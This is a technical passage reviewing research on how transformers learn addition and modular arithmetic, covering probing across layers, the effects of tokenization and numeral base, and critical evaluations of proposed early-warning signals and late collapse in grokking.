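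Networks that wrote the answer as separate digits learned quickly and reliably, whatever kind of input they received, while those that wrote it as one token did not. The output format changes the feedback during training. A network that writes digits makes three predictions among ten options each, and the loss scores each prediction separately. A network that writes one token chooses among a thousand options, and if the correct answer is 578, the loss doesn't reflect that 577 has two correct digits.

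The input format also had some effect. Among the best checkpoints with single-token answers, those with digit inputs got 98.9 percent of answers right, while those with single-token inputs got 85.3 percent. The checkpoints with single-token inputs were least accurate on the units digit, which is consistent with GPT-2-XL's off-by-one errors.

Linear probes at the equals sign showed which answer digits the network had already computed. In networks that output the answer as separate digits, the probes could clearly read only the units digit, and accuracy on the other two remained near chance. In networks that output the answer as a single token, all three digits became readable by the last layer, although the units digit was less readable when the inputs were also single tokens.

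In the usual order, the hundreds digit comes first and can depend on carries from the right. When the team repeated the experiment in this order, later digits became partly readable at the equals sign. In the last layer, probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 11 to 29 percent with digit inputs and from 12 to 69 percent with single-token inputs. A probe for the sum mod 10 can therefore fail at the equals sign simply because the network computes that digit at a later position.

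Hong and colleagues found the same effect in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned the early OLMo-2-7B checkpoint on 7,000 addition problems with numbers up to 999. Its tokenizer splits 1,234 into 123 and 4, so the units digit gets its own token only when the sum is at least 1,000. Adding the helix loss raised accuracy on those sums from 0.6 to 51.0 percent, but on smaller sums only from 0.9 to 6.3 percent. The fine-tuned model had learned a general rule for the units digit, but its higher digits were about as accurate as copying the sum of the nearest training pair.

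### The choice of numeral base

Periods 2 and 5 come from writing numbers in base 10. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on six-digit addition in other bases, the residues changed:

| Base | Readable residues |
|---|---|
| 10 | mod 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | mod 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

They explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits addition mod 10 or mod 15 into separate additions modulo the two prime factors. Addition mod 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of a single prime. In base 16, the Fourier peaks appeared at seemingly arbitrary frequencies.

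The explanation fits the three cases but seems incomplete. The parity of a sum mod 16 still depends only on the parities of the two numbers, so a network could learn parity as a useful part of the answer. Pretrained models also learn n mod 4, which cannot be split either (κ was 95.7 in Llama-3.2-1B). The base-16 network may have used circles that distinguish many values at once, as networks trained on a prime modulus must.

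This result is consistent with the perfect parity probes on base-8 Collatz encoders, because those probes could learn which of eight familiar digits were even, while a probe on number embeddings has to classify tokens that were not in its training data.

### The order of steps across layers

Layers can also be probed one after another to see the order in which a finished model computes a sum. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, using the last position before the answer:

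| Layers | What becomes readable |
|---|---|
| up to about 14 | the form of the expression, such as a + b or a + a |
| about 14 to 19 | carries and the sum |
| up to about 28 | each digit of the sum |
| 23 to 31 | the correct answer as the model's top choice |

The sum is readable before its digits, but this order may come partly from the choice of probe. Each sum probe had to distinguish only ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, so it needed just the units digit within a narrow range. The digit probes had to work across many sums.

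In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar progression. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, which later layers turn into an answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate pathways for different digit positions, even in models that read a number such as 147 as one token.

All these steps happen within one pass through a trained model, so their order across layers does not show the order in which they were learned. An early layer's role may have formed after a later layer's. Establishing when each step formed would require running the same probes at many training checkpoints.

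### Smooth growth and sudden grokking

Fu and colleagues attribute the smooth growth in pretraining to the data. Their language model went through its text about once and kept encountering numbers in new contexts, so it had no small, fixed set of examples to memorize.

Their addition runs are consistent with this. Nine-digit sums almost never repeat, and accuracy on them rose smoothly. The single-token runs repeated about half a million pairs roughly 1,000 times, and the AdamW run that grokked did so more than halfway through training. But the two tasks use different output tokens, so repetition may not be the only cause.

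A pretrained model can still memorize a small, fixed training set, even though its number representation grew gradually from text. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B without the helix loss on 7,000 sums of numbers up to 999, about 0.7 percent of all possible pairs, the model got every training pair right but only 0.8 percent of held-out pairs.

The contrast with grokking is also smaller than it first appears, because the curves measure different things. In modular addition, held-out accuracy jumps, but internal measures such as restricted loss change gradually beforehand. The smooth pretraining curves plot Fourier power and probe accuracy, which are also internal measures, rather than how often the model adds correctly.

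Models trained on fresh data can still improve suddenly, as they do on sparse parity and modular exponentiation. Learning may be smoother when partial structure is useful. In ordinary text, an embedding that only separates round numbers from others already improves some predictions, and learning parity can improve a few more. In sparse parity, finding only some of the relevant bits does not improve accuracy. Multi-token addition is closer to text, because each correct output token lowers the loss even when the rest of the answer is wrong.

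## Forecasting grokking from early measurements

Some internal measures change well before held-out accuracy does, so researchers have tried to use them to forecast whether and when a run will generalize. Accuracy curves don't help, because during the plateau they look the same whether the run is about to generalize or never will.

A useful warning of grokking has to appear before held-out accuracy starts to rise, and it has to be absent from runs that never generalize. Researchers also have to fix its threshold before they look at the test runs, because a threshold chosen from finished runs will fit those runs better than new ones. Each of the main proposals fails at least one of these requirements.

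### Oscillations in the training loss

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to forecast grokking from the training loss alone. The researchers had noticed that the loss oscillated in networks that later grokked. They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic tasks, removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of each loss curve, and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations. They then compared that energy with held-out accuracy at step 10,000 across a grid of learning rates and weight decays.

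The two maps looked alike, and 400 steps is very early for networks that can take about 7,000 to generalize. But the team gave no threshold or error rate. Large learning rates also made the loss oscillate more without leading to grokking. Because the team compared training settings, the results could help identify which settings work, but not when a particular run would generalize.

### Spectral entropy

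Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's hidden states vary in different directions. In their one-layer transformer, each hidden state is a list of 128 numbers. Every 200 steps, they ran the same 512 training pairs through the network and split the variance of the final hidden states among 128 perpendicular directions. If direction k has a share p_k of the variance, the normalized spectral entropy is

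H = −(Σ_k p_k log p_k) / log 128

This entropy is 1 if all directions have equal shares of the variance and 0 if one direction has all of it. An even spread over m directions gives log m / log 128, so an entropy of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 equally strong directions, and 0.61 to about 19.

Truong and colleagues trained the transformer on 20 percent of the pairs for addition mod 97, with ten seeds. Entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when held-out accuracy reached 99 percent, which happened at step 14,360 on average. They treat 0.609 as a critical threshold, but they calculated it from these same runs, so the runs aren't evidence that it can predict grokking in advance.

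The threshold is also an average, and some networks generalize before they reach it. In five runs that the team analyzed in more detail, three had 99 percent accuracy while their entropies were still 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. The claim that entropy collapsed first in all ten main runs relies on a different signal, a drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. That drop came an average of 1,020 steps before accuracy reached 99 percent, so the average warning before accuracy began to rise must have been shorter.

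### The forecast of the grokking step

To forecast when a run will grok, Truong and colleagues fitted this formula:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula gives about 5,500 steps when the entropy is 0.10 above the threshold, and about 1,750 when it is 0.05 above. The team tested the method by fitting the formula to nine seeds and forecasting the tenth. Just before grokking, the error averaged 3.2 percent and was below 20 percent for every seed. On average, the forecast first came within 20 percent of the true grokking step 12,370 steps in advance, and it did so at least 8,800 steps in advance for every seed.

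These results make the method look better than it is. The error is calculated as a percentage of the whole run, so a forecast made near the end can have a small error even if it badly misjudges the remaining time. Suppose a network will grok at step 14,360. A forecast made 200 steps earlier that grokking is still 2,000 steps away overestimates the remaining time tenfold, but its error is only about 13 percent.

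The long warning time is also misleading. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps for every run, which is close to the average grokking step. A run of typical length can therefore get a forecast within 20 percent of its true grokking step before its entropy has changed much, but nobody can confirm this until the run groks. The paper's 95 percent prediction interval, about 6,000 steps either way, is a better guide to the formula's accuracy.

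The entropy gap explained about half of the variance in the time remaining until grokking, compared with 7 percent for the overall size of the weights. The team did not compare the entropy gap with the simplest predictor, the number of steps already taken.

The threshold also changes with the task. It was 0.589 for multiplication and subtraction mod 97, and 0.655 for composing permutations of five objects. On the permutation task, the network typically generalized before entropy fell to 0.609. The sudden drop in entropy came before grokking in only five of the ten permutation runs, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the short runs.

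Low entropy doesn't guarantee generalization either. In an MLP trained on addition mod 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but held-out accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The paper suggests that MLPs lack the right bias for this task. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gromov's networks had no attention and still grokked modular addition.

### Preventing the fall in entropy

Truong and colleagues also tested whether the fall in entropy helps to cause generalization. During training, they mixed each hidden state with a tenth of another example's:

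z′_i = 0.9z_i + 0.1z_j

This kept the entropy from collapsing and raised the average grokking step from 14,360 to 19,420. In another 30 runs, the weights were also rescaled to match their size in ordinary training. Of these runs, 28 grokked, at step 22,664 on average, so a change in weight size does not explain the delay.

The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Mixing makes the network compute the answer to one problem from a hidden state that contains traces of another, and it changes the gradients in ways the team did not measure. Either could slow learning even if entropy had no effect.

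### Curvature of the loss

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, looked for a warning in how the gradient changes from place to place. (This is Yongzhong Xu, not the Xu of the embedding-transfer experiments.) The method starts two copies of the network from the same weights. One takes a training step on batch A and then one on batch B, while the other takes them in the opposite order. If the gradients were constant nearby, both copies would end up with the same weights. The more the gradients change, the further apart the copies tend to end. The commutator defect measures this distance relative to the size of the steps:

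D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the start, and η is the step size. Xu counts the rise as starting when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level.

Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations mod 97, using half of the pairs and three seeds for each operation. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² grokked, but a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab did not. In all 12 runs that grokked, the rise started 600 to 1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90 percent. This is a substantial lead time, because these runs took only about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average to reach that accuracy.

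The signal was much worse at showing which runs would grok. D also grew 30- to 50-fold on the two operations that never generalized. By the end of training, it had grown at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked and at most 47-fold in the others. But the two groups' curves overlapped early in training, when a forecast would be useful.

Another measure in the same paper seems to separate runs better. It is the gap in strength between the second and third strongest directions among the last ten weight updates. This gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs, but in only one of 12 runs without weight decay. The comparison is easy because a researcher already knows whether weight decay is on. A harder test would use the two operations that failed with weight decay, but Xu doesn't report this result for them.

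At lower learning rates, the rise in D started earlier relative to the length of the run, sometimes within the first 5 percent. Xu found that the warning time grew roughly as the grokking step to the power 1.27. The warning time is the grokking step minus the step at which D rises, so an exponent above 1 is unsurprising. It only requires that the rise in D be delayed by a smaller factor than grokking is.

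### The same signal on other tasks

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) then applied the same rule and thresholds to two new tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Among the runs that generalized, the rise came before generalization in 11 of 12 SCAN runs and all 15 bracket runs. The remaining SCAN run had no detectable rise.

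This is good evidence that D tends to rise early, because Xu did not choose the thresholds to fit these tasks. But the rise is little help in predicting how long the wait will be. Each group of three runs below used the same learning rate and differed only in the seed.

| Task | Step at which D rises | Step at which the network generalizes |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN | 1,500 | 4,000 |
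| SCAN | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Brackets | 200 | 2,900 |
| Brackets | 200 | 4,400 |
| Brackets | 200 | 7,500 |

The results for individual runs include only those that generalized, so they give no rate of false alarms.

Raising D artificially had different effects on different tasks. In modular arithmetic, 27 runs with extra pushes generalized no sooner than usual, whether the pushes were along the directions that D measures or along random ones. Similar pushes halved the time to generalize on the bracket task. On SCAN, mild disturbances helped, but a strong one prevented generalization within the training budget.

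### Magnitude potential

Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, proposed a measure of how well a network's output scores cluster by answer. The magnitude potential of a point z describes how well a set of points X covers it:

ρ(z, X) = Σ_{x∈X} w(x) e^{−t·d(x,z)}

Here d is distance and t sets the scale. The weights w(x) make the potential 1 at every point in X, so a dense cluster does not dominate just because it has many points. Each example's ratio is the potential from training examples with the same answer divided by the potential from all training examples, both computed without the example itself. If these potentials are 0.2 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, so examples with other answers provide most of the coverage.

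In an MLP trained on addition mod 37, the average ratio for training pairs rose before held-out accuracy did. The ratio for held-out pairs rose later, at about the same time as held-out accuracy. Torkamani and colleagues report the same dynamics in a one-layer transformer trained on addition mod 113.

The overall size of the weights gave a slightly earlier signal in the MLP, and it is much faster to measure. Training the transformer took 3.7 minutes, but calculating the ratios for 51 checkpoints took about 44 minutes at each scale. Weight size may not be a dependable alternative, though, since according to *ILDR* (2026) it usually shifts at or after the transition.

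Torkamani and colleagues chose the scale mainly by trial and error, using t = 10 for the MLP and t = 0.01 for the transformer. They set no alarm threshold and tested no modular-addition networks that failed to generalize, so it is unclear whether the ratio can distinguish such networks from ones that grok.

### Comparison with Fourier measures

Restricted loss starts to fall thousands of epochs before held-out accuracy rises, but calculating it requires the network's final frequencies. Entropy, curvature and magnitude potential don't require these, so a researcher can use them during a run. However, they don't show whether the network is learning the right rule. For example, the MLP's hidden states became concentrated in a few directions, but not in the waves that modular addition needs.

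Truong and colleagues also tested a Fourier measure that works during training. They took the ten strongest directions in the hidden states, found the best match for each among waves in a + b at all 48 frequencies, and averaged the ten correlations. This requires knowing the task but not which frequencies the trained network will use. In five transformers, the average rose from about 0.12 at the start to 0.62 at grokking, while alignment in the MLP, which failed to grok, stayed near zero. The measure is a promising way to separate runs that grok from runs that don't, although one failed network is little evidence. The transformers' values at grokking ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so no single threshold would have accurately predicted when each one grokked.

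On some tasks, a researcher can also compute restricted and excluded loss during training. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, the correct answers depend on the parities of two integers and form a fixed checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid, so these measures need no information from the finished network. The paper tested them as warnings on four runs that clearly grokked, so its results can't show how often they would give a false alarm. Refit accuracy doesn't need the final frequencies either, but whether it rises before the network's own accuracy depends on the architecture and the kind of refit.

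### Tests with runs that do not grok

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes a more demanding test on fresh seeds, which included 12 runs that did not grok and five that did. Among the grokking runs that triggered an alarm, the alarm came an estimated 574 steps before grokking, with an uncertainty interval from 226 steps after to 2,426 steps before. The signal also rose in a run that never generalized. To avoid such false alarms, the method requires a sustained rise above the run's own baseline, which shortens the warning.

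Song and Ye instead predict whether a network of a given size will grok, without using measurements from the run itself. They estimate how long memorization and generalization each take as the model and dataset change in size. Consistent grokking starts near the model size at which the two times are equal. Their fitted laws correctly predicted the qualitative behavior at new sizes, but the exact numbers were often off, and each new training setup needed its own calibration.

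### Late loss of generalization

Even when a forecast of grokking is correct, the network may not keep its accuracy. On the bracket task, at the highest learning rate, accuracy rose above or fell below 98 percent more than 80 times per run. One network first reached 98 percent at step 900 but did not stay at or above that level for three measurements in a row until step 11,900.

A network can also lose its ability to generalize long after it seems stable. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained an MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and later fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. With a little weight decay, test accuracy declined only slightly. In a transformer trained on addition mod 113, average held-out accuracy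 fell from 97 to 68 percent. That is still far above chance, which is below 1 percent, although the abstract describes the drop as a collapse to chance.

Three Fourier frequencies held about 28 percent of the power in the transformer's embeddings at a checkpoint before grokking, 89 percent at peak accuracy and 12 percent after accuracy declined. Yet the network was 13 percent accurate at the first of these checkpoints and 60 percent accurate at the last, when its output scores still depended most strongly on the same three frequencies. The embeddings alone were therefore a poor guide to what the network could do.

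Prakash and Martin propose a warning sign that requires only the weights. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and compare the resulting spectrum with the one expected for a random matrix. An eigenvalue far outside the expected range, which they call a correlation trap, indicates that a few weights have become unusually large. The transformer had no traps before grokking or at peak accuracy, but an average of about five per matrix after accuracy declined. The number of traps rose at about the same time as accuracy fell, so traps are better for detecting a loss of generalization than for forecasting one.
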